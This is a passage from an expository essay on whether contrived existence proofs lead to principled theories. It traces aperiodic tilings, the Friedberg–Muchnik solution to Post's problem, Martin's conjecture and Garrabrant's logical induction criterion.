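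This construction, called cut-and-project, has endless instances and a simple explanation of why they don't repeat. Yves Meyer had studied the same kind of point set around 1970, motivated by harmonic analysis, the study of functions as sums of waves. De Bruijn rediscovered the idea without knowing of Meyer's work, according to Allouche and Meyer (2014). Other mathematicians then developed de Bruijn's method into an algebraic theory, which Bielefeld University's *Cut and Project* describes as a reformulation of Meyer's work.

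Physics gave people a reason to care about tilings that never repeat. Textbooks defined crystals by a repeating lattice of atoms, and no such lattice has fivefold or tenfold symmetry. In 1982 Dan Shechtman, who didn't know about the earlier mathematics, fired electrons at a metal alloy and saw sharp spots in a pattern with tenfold symmetry. Colleagues ridiculed him and referees rejected the work before he published it in 1984. Alan Mackay had already calculated a tenfold pattern of spots from a Penrose tiling, and Au-Yang and Perk (2013), in *Quasicrystals*, say that this and the work of Paul Steinhardt and his collaborators helped convince physicists. Shechtman received the 2011 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering quasicrystals, materials whose atoms are ordered but never repeat.

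### The hat

Penrose's two tiles left open whether one tile could be enough. In 2010 Joan Taylor, an amateur mathematician in Australia, found a marked hexagon that can cover the plane, but only in a pattern that never repeats. She worked out the details with the physicist Joshua Socolar. But the hexagon's rules also restrict tiles that do not touch, so enforcing them by shape alone in the plane requires a tile whose parts are separate or joined only at points.

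David Smith, who explores shapes for pleasure, found the hat in November 2022. It consists of eight kites from three neighbouring hexagons in a grid, where each hexagon is cut into six kites by lines joining the midpoints of opposite sides. Working mostly by hand, with some help from puzzle software, Smith built large patches of hats but could not find a repeating pattern. Craig Kaplan's program then surrounded a hat with at least sixteen complete rings of hats. The previous record for a shape that cannot tile the plane was six rings. Bruneau and Whittaker (2023), in *Planar aperiodic tile sets*, call this approach completely different from earlier ones, which usually began with a tiling and added rules to stop it repeating.

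In the computer's patches, mirror-image hats were rare and evenly spread, and three ordinary hats surrounded each one. These four hats form one type of cluster, and the remaining hats form three more, a single hat and two kinds of pair. Smith and colleagues simplified the outlines of the four clusters to a hexagon, a triangle, a parallelogram and a pentagon. Copies of these "metatiles" combine into four larger ones that fit together in the same way, although their proportions change slightly. Repeating the step gives patches of any size, so the hat tiles the plane.

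They also had to prove that every tiling by hats groups into these clusters, and in only one way. Two of them wrote separate programs to check the many cases, a calculation they called "essentially unenlightening". Once the hierarchy is forced, a tiling by hats, like one by Robinson's tiles, cannot have a period, and for the same reason.

Their other proof explains more and doesn't require a long list of cases. The hat's edges have two lengths, 1 and √3, and either can be changed without affecting how the tiles fit together. Shrinking one length to zero turns each hat into a shape made of eight equilateral triangles, and shrinking the other gives a shape made of four. If the hats repeated, both new tilings would repeat too, and Smith and colleagues show that one tiling's grid of repeats would have to be a scaled copy of the other's. When the triangles are the same size in both, the areas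 differ by a factor of 2, so the scale would be √2. That is impossible, because the square of any distance on a triangular grid has the form x² + xy + y² for whole numbers x and y, and no two nonzero numbers of that form have a ratio of 2.

The proof also shows that the hat's two side lengths can be any two different positive numbers and the tile will still be aperiodic. If the lengths are equal, the shape can tile periodically when combined with its mirror image. Within months, the same four people found that this equal-length shape is aperiodic without its mirror image, and they curved its edges to make the Spectre, which cannot fit together with its mirror image at all.

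### Simplification, play and physics

Aperiodic tiles give better support than Weierstrass's function did to the hope that odd constructions lead to principled theories. One of the two general conditions, the forced hierarchy, came directly from simplifying Berger's tiles, first by Robinson and then in Mozes's theorem, 23 years after Berger's publication. Smith and colleagues followed Berger's approach for their hierarchical proof, which helps explain how they went from a curious shape to a finished paper in four months. The hat itself came from play, and no theory had predicted it.

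The cut-and-project method owes much less to Berger. Meyer came to it from harmonic analysis and de Bruijn from Penrose's tiles, and Shechtman's alloy made it important. Nevertheless, Michael Baake, Franz Gähler and Lorenzo Sadun showed that the hat's tilings are cut-and-project tilings.

It helped that researchers could measure progress by counting the tiles, whereas those who have built an awkward agent have no comparable number to reduce. Jeandel and Rao emphasise that the attempts to shrink the set also introduced new methods. Jarkko Kari's set of 14 coloured squares, from 1996, makes each row represent a number and the next row the same number multiplied by one of two fixed factors. He chose the factors so that no series of multiplications leads back to the starting number, which prevents repetition without a hierarchy of blocks. Karel Culik reduced the set to 13. Jeandel and Rao then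 used a computer to find a set of 11 and proved that no smaller set works.

Neither general condition covers every case, and Berger's theorem implies that no theory can provide a test that a computer could always carry out to pick out exactly the sets that tile the plane. *Two Tiling is Undecidable* (Stade, 2025) proved that the same limit applies even to pairs of polygons. In the proof, one tile is a stick of hexagons that can be designed to imitate any set of Wang's squares, and the other is a staple-shaped tile that enforces the rules.

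Mathematicians still use ugly constructions. In 2022 Rachel Greenfeld and Terence Tao disproved the conjecture that, in any number of dimensions, a single tile that can fill space by sliding alone can also do so periodically. They had tried to prove the conjecture in three dimensions, got stuck, and went back through the old constructions, starting with Berger's. They then treated the problem as programming, with each equation imposing one constraint on the tile. In Quanta Magazine's *‘Nasty’ Geometry Breaks Decades-Old Tiling Conjecture*, Tao calls the result "a nasty tile". They did not work out how many dimensions it needs.

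Work in 2026 has made the theory more systematic. Bandt and Meyer (2026), in *Quasicrystal model sets from overlapping self-similar attractors*, combine cut-and-project with self-similarity, so one calculation produces patterns with both kinds of structure. *An aperiodic set of Wang tiles for every quadratic irrational* (2026) replaces isolated examples with an infinite family of sets of coloured squares. The family has one set for each irrational number that solves a quadratic equation with whole-number coefficients, such as √2 or the golden ratio.

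## Problems of intermediate difficulty: a construction that stayed artificial

Within a few years, Robinson had replaced Berger's ugly tiles with six tidy ones. But nobody seems to have found a natural example of the kind of set that Albert Muchnik and Richard Friedberg independently proved to exist in 1956 and 1957. Each constructed two sets of numbers that answered a question the logician Emil Post had asked in 1944, and their method became a basic tool of the field.

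### Post's problem

A set of whole numbers is decidable if some program correctly answers, for every number, whether it is in the set. A set is computably enumerable (c.e.) if some program lists its members, in any order and perhaps for ever. Every member of a c.e. set eventually appears on the list, but if a number is not in the set, you may wait for ever without finding out. Post (1944), in *Recursively enumerable sets of positive integers and their decision problems*, noted that a set is decidable exactly when both it and its complement are c.e., because you can then run both listing programs until the number appears on one of the lists.

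Many mathematical problems have this form. You can list the theorems of a formal system by generating every proof, and the polynomial equations with whole-number solutions by trying every possible solution. The halting problem, which Turing proved undecidable, is also c.e., because you can run all programs side by side and list the ones that stop.

To compare undecidable sets, suppose a program can look up whether particular numbers are in a set B, as many times as it needs. Turing called the source of these answers an oracle. If some program with oracle B decides A, then B computes A. Two sets that compute each other have the same Turing degree. The halting problem computes every c.e. set, because to find out whether n is in the set, we can write a program that lists the set and stops when n appears, then look up whether that program halts.

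Post asked whether any c.e. set is undecidable but unable to compute the halting problem. He pointed out that this mattered in practice, because if there were no such sets, one could always prove a c.e. problem undecidable by showing that it computes a problem already known to be undecidable. After thirty pages he was still "completely on the fence" about whether such sets exist.

Post had looked for a property that would force a set to be intermediate. One candidate was a simple set, a c.e. set that leaves out infinitely many numbers but shares a member with every infinite c.e. set. A program can build one by listing all c.e. sets in parallel and taking from the e-th the first number to appear that is greater than 2e. At most n of the numbers up to 2n get in, so infinitely many stay out. If a program could list the numbers left out, the simple set would have to contain one of them, which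 is impossible, so the set is undecidable. Post proved that a stricter kind of simple set cannot compute the halting problem if the program must fix all its questions to the oracle in advance. He correctly doubted that this would hold when each question may depend on earlier answers. In 1965 C. E. M. Yates built a set whose complement is as thin as it can be in Post's sense, and which still computes the halting problem.

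### Two sets that cannot compute each other

In 1954 Post and Stephen Kleene had already constructed two sets that are both computable from the halting problem, though neither is computable from the other. But their construction used answers to the halting problem, so there was no guarantee that a program could list the sets. Friedberg, then a student at Harvard, and Muchnik, in Moscow, avoided the need for those answers by guessing and correcting their guesses.

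Number all the programs that can use an oracle, and start with two empty sets, A and B. Numbers may enter a set but never leave it, so both sets will be c.e. The aim is to meet every requirement on an endless list:

1. Program 1 with oracle B does not decide A.
2. Program 1 with oracle A does not decide B.
3. Program 2 with oracle B does not decide A, and so on.

This is enough to solve Post's problem. If A were decidable, B would compute it without using the oracle. If A computed the halting problem, it would also compute B, because the halting problem computes B. The same argument applies to B, so both sets are intermediate.

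To meet the first requirement, we reserve a number x that is not yet in A, called the requirement's witness, and run program 1 on x using the current B. If the program never answers "no", we leave x out of A, and the program fails on x. If it does answer "no", we put x into A, which makes the answer wrong. That answer may depend on what the program looked up in B, so from then on B must not change up to the largest number the program looked up.

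But other requirements will call for adding numbers to B. Friedberg and Muchnik gave priority to requirements earlier on the list. Work on a requirement may spoil the ones below it but not the ones above. When a requirement is spoiled, or "injured", it gets a new witness larger than any number used so far, and work on it starts again.

Suppose requirement 1 has witness 3 and requirement 2 has witness 4. At stage 50, program 1 with oracle A outputs that 4 is not in B, after checking that 3 is not in A. We put 4 into B, which meets requirement 2 for now. At stage 90, program 1 with oracle B outputs that 3 is not in A. Requirement 1 has priority, so we put 3 into A. This injures requirement 2, which relied on 3 being absent from A. Requirement 2 then gets a new witness, perhaps 1,000, which is too large to affect the computation that requirement 1 depends on, so requirement 1 stays met permanently.

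Nothing can injure requirement 1, so we act on it at most once. We act on requirement 2 at most twice, once before requirement 1's action and once after. In general, we act on the n-th requirement at most once before any action on the requirements above it and once after each such action, which comes to at most 2^(n−1) times. Every requirement therefore has a last witness, and its program fails on that witness. No program can tell in general when the last injury has happened, but the proof only uses the fact that the injuries stop.

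### A theory of the method

A and B are of no interest in themselves, since renumbering the programs or choosing other witnesses gives different sets that serve just as well. The method of ranking requirements and letting each be injured finitely often is much more general, and logicians built a theory around it. In 1964 Gerald Sacks proved that whenever one c.e. set is strictly harder than another, a third lies strictly between them. His proof required a version of the method that handles infinitely many injuries. *Ordinal Recursion Theory* says that Friedberg and Muchnik's argument "marked the advent of modern recursion theory", and extends it to computations that continue through infinite ordinals. Logicians still use the method regularly. For example, *A computably enumerable many-one degree with no least finite-one degree* (2026) proves its main theorem with a finite-injury construction.

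The intermediate sets are still artificial. Sutner (2009), in *Computational Processes and Incompleteness*, quotes Martin Davis's observation that nobody had produced an intermediate c.e. set whose decision problem "had been previously studied and named", and Klaus Ambos-Spies and Peter Fejer's remark that the sets "have as their only purpose to be a solution". You can encode an intermediate problem in ordinary mathematics. William Boone constructed finitely presented groups whose word problem (telling whether two expressions stand for the same element) has any c.e. degree you choose. But to make that degree intermediate, you have to build the group from a set like A.

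Even the construction of A and B is not intermediate as a whole, because the two sets together compute the halting problem. Requirement 1 never changes its witness, so you can look up whether that number is ever added to A. If it is, you run the construction until it goes in. Either way, Requirement 2's witness is then final, and you can continue down the list. To learn whether a program p halts, you find a requirement on A whose program runs p and answers "no" if p halts. The requirement's final witness is in A exactly when p halts. Robert Soare proved for the original construction that the two sets together compute the halting problem, and Sutner proved it for a simpler one.

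Some general conditions do make a set intermediate. In 1991 Leo Harrington and Soare found one of the kind Post had wanted, stated only in terms of how a set relates to other c.e. sets. Another comes from the study of randomness. A set is K-trivial if, for every n, the shortest description of its first n yes-or-no answers is at most a fixed constant longer than the shortest description of n itself. In 2003 Rod Downey, Denis Hirschfeldt, André Nies and Frank Stephan showed that no K-trivial set computes the halting problem, and they built an undecidable c.e. one without any injuries. The condition is short, has infinitely many instances, and owes little to Friedberg and Muchnik, but the instances are still sets that people made for the purpose.

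### Martin's conjecture

In the 1970s Donald A. Martin proposed a conjecture that would explain the lack of natural examples. Given any set X, the halting problem for programs with oracle X is harder than X. Logicians call it the jump of X and write it X′. Natural degrees seem to form a single line, and *Uniform Martin's conjecture, locally* (2019) adds that nothing natural seems to lie strictly between a natural degree and its jump. (Natural axiom systems line up by strength in a similar way, according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021).)

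Mathematics has no definition of "natural", so Martin looked for properties that the known natural constructions share. *Martin's Conjecture in the Enumeration Degrees* (2025) lists two, definability and relativization. A definition relativizes if it still makes sense when every program gets the same oracle X, as the definition of the halting problem does. Such a definition gives a function f that takes each oracle X to a problem f(X). This function should be degree-invariant, meaning that oracles of the same degree give problems of the same degree.

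Roughly, Martin conjectured that for every definable function of this kind, the value eventually has a constant degree, has the same degree as X, or is an iterated jump of X, where the iteration may continue through infinite ordinals. "Eventually" means for every X that computes some fixed set. A natural intermediate set would presumably give a function whose value always lies strictly between X and X′, which the conjecture rules out.

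Friedberg and Muchnik's construction also works with any oracle X and gives a set strictly between X and X′. But nothing in the construction ensures that two oracles of the same degree lead to sets of the same degree, so it is not a counterexample. Sacks asked in 1963 whether any solution to Post's problem could have this property, called degree invariance. Alistair Lachlan proved in 1975 that no solution can have it uniformly, meaning with a computable rule that turns translations between two oracles into translations between the two resulting sets.

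Martin stated the conjecture under the axiom of determinacy, which contradicts the axiom of choice and in effect excludes functions that nobody could define. The conjecture fails if arbitrary choices are allowed. Lutz and Siskind (2023) gave a counterexample in *Part 1 of Martin's Conjecture for order-preserving and measure-preserving functions*, and Yu (2026) adapts it in *Order-preserving maps of the Turing degrees*. Choose an uncountably long sequence of sets, each harder to compute than all the earlier ones, and let f(X) be the first that X does not compute. Then f cannot settle on the degree of any set Y, because some X far enough up computes Y but not f(X). Also, f(X) does not always compute X, because X may contain information that f(X) lacks.

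Theodore Slaman and John Steel proved the uniform case of the conjecture in the 1980s. *The uniform Martin's conjecture for many-one degrees* (2016) concludes from this that the natural Turing degrees are essentially the iterates of the jump. Lutz and Siskind proved the first part, that f(X) either settles on one degree or computes X, when f takes harder oracles to equally hard or harder problems. Yu obtained the same result from different assumptions, with ChatGPT's help on the technical details. The full conjecture still appears unproved.

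Martin's conjecture is a good reason to expect no natural problem of intermediate difficulty, but even a proof of the conjecture would not rule one out. The conjecture describes what f does for sufficiently hard oracles, whereas Post's problem concerns the case with no oracle. A function could have an intermediate value with no oracle and still behave like the jump for sufficiently hard ones. A problem from, say, number theory might also be natural without relativizing in any obvious way.

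### Asking for something slightly different

According to *A Survey of Muchnik and Medvedev degrees* (2010), most theories, such as group theory, grew out of a wealth of examples, but the theory of the c.e. degrees still had few natural examples even after it matured. Stephen Simpson hoped to find more among problems that have many acceptable solutions. *Mass problems and intuitionistic higher-order logic* (2014) includes a translation of Muchnik's paper on such problems. Under Muchnik reducibility, problem P is no harder than problem Q if every solution of Q computes some solution of P.

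Simpson considered problems whose solutions are infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and for which a program can eventually detect any wrong sequence. One of the hardest is to mark every sentence of arithmetic true or false so that the result is consistent and agrees with PA. A natural problem of intermediate difficulty is to produce a random sequence, one that passes every effective statistical test. No program can do this unaided, but a program given any such marking can. Most random sequences, however, don't enable a program to compute such a marking.

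This does not solve Post's problem. Simpson's structure contains a copy of the c.e. degrees, but the problem of producing a random sequence is incomparable in difficulty with every intermediate set in that copy, and those sets are as artificial as before.

*Lawvere-Tierney topologies for computability theorists* (2021) gives another natural problem that can have several right answers. The task is to name a program that never halts, given two programs of which at most one halts. No procedure can always do this. If one could, we could write two programs, each of which runs the procedure on the pair and halts exactly if the procedure names it. The named program would then halt, so the procedure would be wrong. The problem is still strictly easier than the halting problem.

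Changing the machine also yields a problem of intermediate difficulty, without an artificial construction. *An Explicit Solution to Post's Problem over the Reals* considers idealised machines that do exact arithmetic on real numbers. Such a machine can confirm that a number is a fraction by trying every fraction, but it cannot decide whether any given real number is one. This problem is still easier than the halting problem for these machines.

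AI systems have recently begun to prove theorems about degrees. Gemini Deep Think discovered the main result of *A Computably Enumerable tt-Degree Without Computably Enumerable Irreducible m-Degrees* (2026), which concerns finer ways of comparing c.e. sets. *Baire measurable functions and automorphisms of the truth-table degrees* (2026) cites *Rigidity of the Turing degrees*, a preprint that OpenAI released in September 2026. Rigidity means that you cannot rearrange the degrees without changing which ones compute which. By an earlier theorem of Slaman and Hugh Woodin, it follows that the degree of every set definable in arithmetic, including Friedberg's and Muchnik's, can be defined from the ordering alone. A contrived set can therefore have a definite place in the structure. None of these results appears to give a natural answer to Post's question.

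### Ladner's gaps and Gödel's sentence

Richard Ladner proved a similar theorem in 1975 about how quickly computers can solve problems. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input. NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Ladner showed that if P and NP differ, some problem in NP is neither in P nor NP-complete. He constructed such a problem by taking an NP-complete problem and deleting all inputs in certain ranges of length. Each range he kept continues until the next fast program on a list has failed to solve the new problem, and each deleted range continues until the next attempt to reduce the original problem to the new one has failed.

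Researchers have long had natural candidates for intermediate problems, such as factoring whole numbers, although proving any of them intermediate would also prove that P and NP differ. There is also a theorem of the kind Martin wanted for one large family, constraint satisfaction problems. In these, you assign values from a finite list to variables, subject to fixed types of constraint. In 2017 Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently proved that every such problem is either in P or NP-complete.

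Gödel's incompleteness theorem did acquire natural examples, after 46 years. His 1931 sentence amounts to "this sentence has no proof in PA", which nobody would have wanted to prove for its own sake. In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a true statement of ordinary combinatorics that PA cannot prove. It strengthens a version of Ramsey's theorem that PA can prove: if every group of k numbers from 1 to N is given one of c colours, and N is large enough, then some set of m numbers has all its groups of k in the same colour. Paris and Harrington also required the set to have at least as many members as its smallest number, so {3, 7, 20} qualifies but {4, 7, 20} does not. A large enough N still always exists, but PA cannot prove this because the smallest such N grows too fast as k, m and c increase.

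Reuben Goodstein published his theorem about certain sequences of whole numbers in 1944, and Paris and Laurence Kirby proved only in 1982 that PA cannot prove it. His theorem therefore avoids a suspicion you might have about the extra requirement, that it is there only to make the statement unprovable in PA. Gödel contributed more to the Paris–Harrington result than Friedberg and Muchnik did to the later conditions for intermediate sets. Paris and Harrington showed that their statement implies the consistency of PA, so by Gödel's second theorem PA cannot prove it. The statement came from Ramsey theory and the study of models of arithmetic.

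For Post's problem, the answers to the four questions depend on whether they are asked about the method or the sets it produced. Friedberg and Muchnik combined properties that nobody had managed to combine, though nobody had shown them to be incompatible either. Nearly everything about their sets was arbitrary. Their construction led directly to a general theory of the method within a decade. General conditions for the sets took more than thirty years to find, the one based on randomness came from other work, and there is still no natural example. This is strong evidence against expecting every toy existence proof to lead to a principled theory of the thing it constructs. Building a contrived agent may likewise lead to a very good technique for building more of them, but not to a principled theory of agents.

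## Logical induction: two awkward algorithms and the condition that united them

Logical induction is the best evidence within agent foundations that ugly constructions can lead to a clean theory. By 2015, researchers had two algorithms for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Each algorithm had a property the other lacked, and at least one inventor was embarrassed by their algorithm. In February 2016, Scott Garrabrant noticed that both properties follow from a single condition about betting, as do many others that neither algorithm was meant to have.

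### Guessing before proving

Mathematicians often have views on how likely a statement is to be true before they can prove or refute it, as with famous conjectures. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of a large number N that nobody has yet tried to divide by anything. The prime number theorem makes 1/ln N a reasonable probability that N is prime, or about 1 in 230 for a number with 100 digits, even though the axioms of arithmetic determine whether N is prime.

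Coherent probabilities don't allow such views, so a realistic reasoner has to begin with incoherent ones and improve them. We can think of the reasoner as a program that fills in a huge table of probabilities, with a row for each sentence of arithmetic and a column for each day, one column at a time. You can check the table by following each row to the right, to see whether the sentence's probabilities settle down and whether the settled values are coherent. You can also read down the diagonal, taking the first sentence on the first day, the second on the second day and so on, to see whether the entries are sensible guesses before anyone could have worked out the answers.

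A program that does well along the rows may still do badly on the diagonal, because it can write nonsense in each row until it finds a proof and still have every row settle on coherent values.

### The Demski prior

In 2012 Abram Demski published the Demski prior, a method that does well along the rows. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes a slightly modified version. The process starts with the axioms of a theory such as PA. It writes a random computer program by tossing coins and treats the program's output as a list of sentences. If the list is consistent with everything accepted so far, the process accepts it, and otherwise discards it. It then tosses the coins again for a new program, and so on forever. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the process eventually accepts it.

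These probabilities are coherent because, with probability 1, the accepted sentences form a consistent theory that settles every question, and any weighted mixture of such theories obeys the laws of probability. Every sentence that is consistent with the axioms has a probability above 0. If a 20-bit program prints only that sentence, the coins have a 2^(−20) chance, about one in a million, of producing the program on the first try.

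No computer can check consistency in general, so a real program approximates the process. On day n it samples 2^n random programs, runs each for 2^n steps, and searches proofs of length up to 2^n for contradictions. Its entries in each row approach the right values, but nothing was guaranteed about the entries along the way.

Garrabrant came to the problem separately. His first idea was to find sets of sentences whose probabilities should add up to 1 but didn't, and to keep adjusting them until they did. In December 2013 he described it to Demski, whom he knew only from a local meet-up, and who thought it was either wrong or equivalent to his own method. The two worked on Garrabrant's version together until they noticed that learning "A implies B" could sharply lower the probability of B. That is a bad sign, because "A implies B" is true whenever B is true, so learning it should never count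 against B.

### The Benford test

In August 2014 Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI and discussed giving probability 1/10 to the claim that some very late digit of π is 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed a more definite target, the Benford test.

Benford's law describes how often each digit comes first in many collections of numbers. Powers of 3 provably obey it. A number begins with 1 exactly when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is less than log₁₀(2), about 0.301. The logarithms of successive powers of 3 increase by log₁₀(3) each time. Because log₁₀(3) is irrational, their fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30.1% of the powers begin with 1.

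*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to powers of 3 that are far too large to calculate. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s. The n-th test sentence is "the first digit of 3↑…↑3, with n arrows, is 1". A program passes if its probabilities for these sentences tend to log₁₀(2), about 0.301, as n grows, even though it has far too little time to find the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues assume, without proof, that these powers also follow Benford's law and that no quick method can do better than assigning each sentence a probability of 0.301.

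A program could cheat by always printing 0.301, so the test also has a general version. It covers any easily recognised sequence of sentences in which a proportion p are true and no fast program can select a subset with a noticeably different proportion. The program being tested must give these sentences probabilities that tend to p. Specifically, among the first m sentences that a K-bit program selects, the proportion that are true may differ from p by at most a constant times K√(log log m)/√m, which is roughly how far the proportion of heads strays from its expected value in m coin tosses.

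Garrabrant and a small group failed for months to find anything that passed. In March 2015 he found an algorithm that did, though he thought it was hacky and ugly. To assign a probability to sentence number N, it tries the candidates 0/N, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. It considers every short program X that could define a class of similar sentences, and every short program Y that could pick out an exceptional part of that class. Suppose 400 settled sentences fit both X and Y, and 120 of them are true. The candidate 0.5 differs from the observed proportion, 0.3, by 0.2, and the algorithm multiplies this difference by √400 to get 4. The same difference on 4 sentences would give 0.4. The algorithm then divides the result by a quantity that grows with the length of Y. The candidate's score for that X and Y is either this number or the length of X in bits, whichever is larger. For each Y, the algorithm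 uses the X that gives the lowest score. It then chooses the candidate whose highest score across all Y is smallest.

The proof works if you put a length in bits and a statistical error on the same scale, though there is no other mathematical reason to do so. Garrabrant and colleagues also admit that they tailored the definition of a patternless sequence to their needs, and that the theory of algorithmic randomness might supply other definitions. The algorithm assigns one probability to one sentence at each stage, and they did not try to make these probabilities satisfy the laws of probability in the limit.

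### Trying to get both

Later in 2015 Garrabrant adjusted the framework so he could compare the Benford algorithm with the Demski prior, then set out to find one algorithm with the properties of both. He hoped that any such algorithm would have to be less hacky. This is a specific case of the hope that toy existence proofs lead to theories, although his account of it dates from after he had succeeded.

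His first step, in July 2015, was to define inductive coherence, which strengthens coherence in the limit so that it also constrains the diagonal. Write M_n(φ) for the probability of φ on day n, and consider only sequences of sentences that a program can write down in polynomial time. There are three conditions:

1. The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
2. If each sentence in a sequence provably implies the next, then M_n(φ_n) settles on some value.
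3. If exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is provably true for every n, then their probabilities on day n add up to a total that tends to 1.

If every φ_n is a theorem, then φ_n and two copies of a contradiction satisfy the third condition, so M_n(φ_n) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Coherence in the limit also follows, because a sequence may repeat the same sentence forever.

A couple of months later, Fallenstein showed that a modified Demski prior is inductively coherent. But the three conditions do not lead to a probability of 1/10 for each possible value of a late digit of π, and Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that they did not yet see how to reconcile the two approaches.

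Work on the other property continued in parallel. In November 2015 Garrabrant presented a cleaner algorithm for the Benford test based on "sleeping experts", forecasters that may each decline to forecast on some days. In January 2016 he passed a stronger version of the test using a lemma that Jessica Taylor had proved for another purpose. Scoring the forecasters was difficult because the answers take longer and longer to arrive. Suppose a single late digit of π determines a thousand sentences in a row. A forecaster that gives each of them 50% is right to do so, but if they all turn out to be true, a forecaster that rashly gave them 100% scores far better. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor published a remedy that scores forecasters only on well-separated questions whose answers do not depend on one another.

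In April 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* presented the two lines of work as separate successes. It reported that the methods for one problem did not seem to help with the other, and that the solutions appeared "quite difficult to reconcile". Garrabrant had reconciled them two months earlier, but for much of that year he and his colleagues were unsure whether to make the result public.

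### No efficient trader gets rich

He had noticed, while walking to work, that both properties are special cases of a condition on gamblers. Imagine a gambler with finite starting wealth who sees the probabilities each day and can bet whenever it suits. The condition is that no such gambler can win an unlimited amount. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, make this precise by treating probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.7 means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 70 cents. The exact statement needs five definitions:

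- A market is a computable sequence of price lists. The list for day n gives every sentence φ a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1.
- A deductive process is a computable sequence of growing finite lists of sentences, D₁, D₂ and so on. For example, D_n could contain every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters.
- A trader is a sequence of strategies. Its strategy for day n fixes how many shares to buy or sell in finitely many sentences, as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day. The trader is efficient if a program can write down the n-th strategy in a time polynomial in n.
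- A world is a labelling of every sentence as true or false. It is plausible on day n if it respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in D_n true.
- A trader exploits the market if its net worth, calculated for every day and for every world plausible on that day, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor.

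To see how this covers the Benford test, suppose that the market prices every test sentence at 0.50. A trader can sell a share for 50 cents and then owe $1 if the sentence is true. About 30.1% of the sentences are true, so on 1,000 settled sales the trader takes in $500 and pays out about $301, for a profit of $199. If it sold a share every day for 10,000 days while every sentence was still unsettled, there would be a plausible world in which all of them were true and its net worth was −$5,000. To avoid this, it waits until the deductive process has settled one sentence before it sells a share in another. The waits are extremely long, but the number of days is unlimited. Because about 30.1% of the sentences the trader selects are also true, its possible losses stay bounded while its profits grow without limit.

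Suppose a share in a sentence costs 60 cents and a share in its negation costs 30 cents, so the two probabilities add up to 0.9. A trader can buy one of each for 90 cents. Exactly one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains 10 cents immediately. If it buys one pair a day at these prices, it gains $100 in 1,000 days. The trader doesn't need to predict whether the sentence is true, and it profits even if nobody can ever prove or refute the sentence.

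This trader breaks the continuity rule if it buys whole shares whenever the total is below $1 and none at exactly $1. It can instead buy a number of shares equal to the gap in dollars. At a total of 90 cents, it buys a tenth of a share in each and gains 1 cent a day, so its profit still grows without limit.

### Why such a market exists

The prices on a given day depend on the trades, and the trades depend on the prices, so the proof has to deal with this circularity. For example, if traders could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more, no price would stop their trading. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must make no trade at some price in between.

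When there is only one trader, any list of prices can be adjusted by adding to each price the number of shares the trader wants to buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it wants to sell. A result below 0 is raised to 0, and a result above 1 is lowered to 1. For example, if there is only one sentence and the trader wants 0.6 − p shares at price p, a price of 0.2 becomes 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. At 0.6 the trader wants nothing, so the price stays there. With many sentences, the possible price lists form a cube with one dimension for each sentence. The adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some point of the cube unchanged. At that point the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit in any world.

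A computer can't always find the exact point, but it can try lists of fractions until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, no matter which sentences turn out to be true. Over all days, these gains add up to at most $1.

The remaining step is to combine all efficient traders into one. A program can list them by going through every pair of a trading program and a polynomial time limit. It gives trader number k a separate account for each whole-number budget of b dollars, and scales down the trades in each account so that it can never lose more than b. It multiplies each account's trades by 2^(−k−b) and adds them together. The combined trader can lose at most $2, because the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b is 2. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined one could too. Suppose trader 3 made $1 million with a budget of $5. Its trades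 are multiplied by 2^(−8), or 1/256, so the combined trader would make at least $3,900 even if every other account lost its full budget.

Each day, the algorithm computes the combined trader's strategy and sets prices at which that strategy earns almost nothing. The combined trader never makes more than $1 in total, so no efficient trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and Taylor had the core of this argument on the day Garrabrant thought of the condition.

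### The properties that came free

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed their algorithm to have only two of these, being computable and hard to exploit, and they prove that ten more follow. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the algorithm lacked the property. The first version they found already had nearly all the properties in the final paper.

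For instance, the price of every sentence converges. If a price swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could gain 20 cents on each swing by buying at 40 and selling at 60. The price of a sentence that the axioms can't refute also doesn't converge to 0. If it did, a trader could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, and so on, spending at most $1 on an unlimited number of shares. There would always be a plausible world in which those shares paid out.

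Logical inductors also learn patterns long before the individual cases are proved. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all inputs. The sentence "on input n it outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, and running the program would prove it, though perhaps only after an astronomical time. The sentence's price on day n still tends to 1 as n grows, because otherwise a trader could keep buying these shares at a discount and wait for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

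A logical inductor for PA comes to trust PA in the same way. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) symbols or fewer" tends to 1. The price of "PA is consistent", which puts no limit on proof length, converges to a value below 1 because PA can't prove it.

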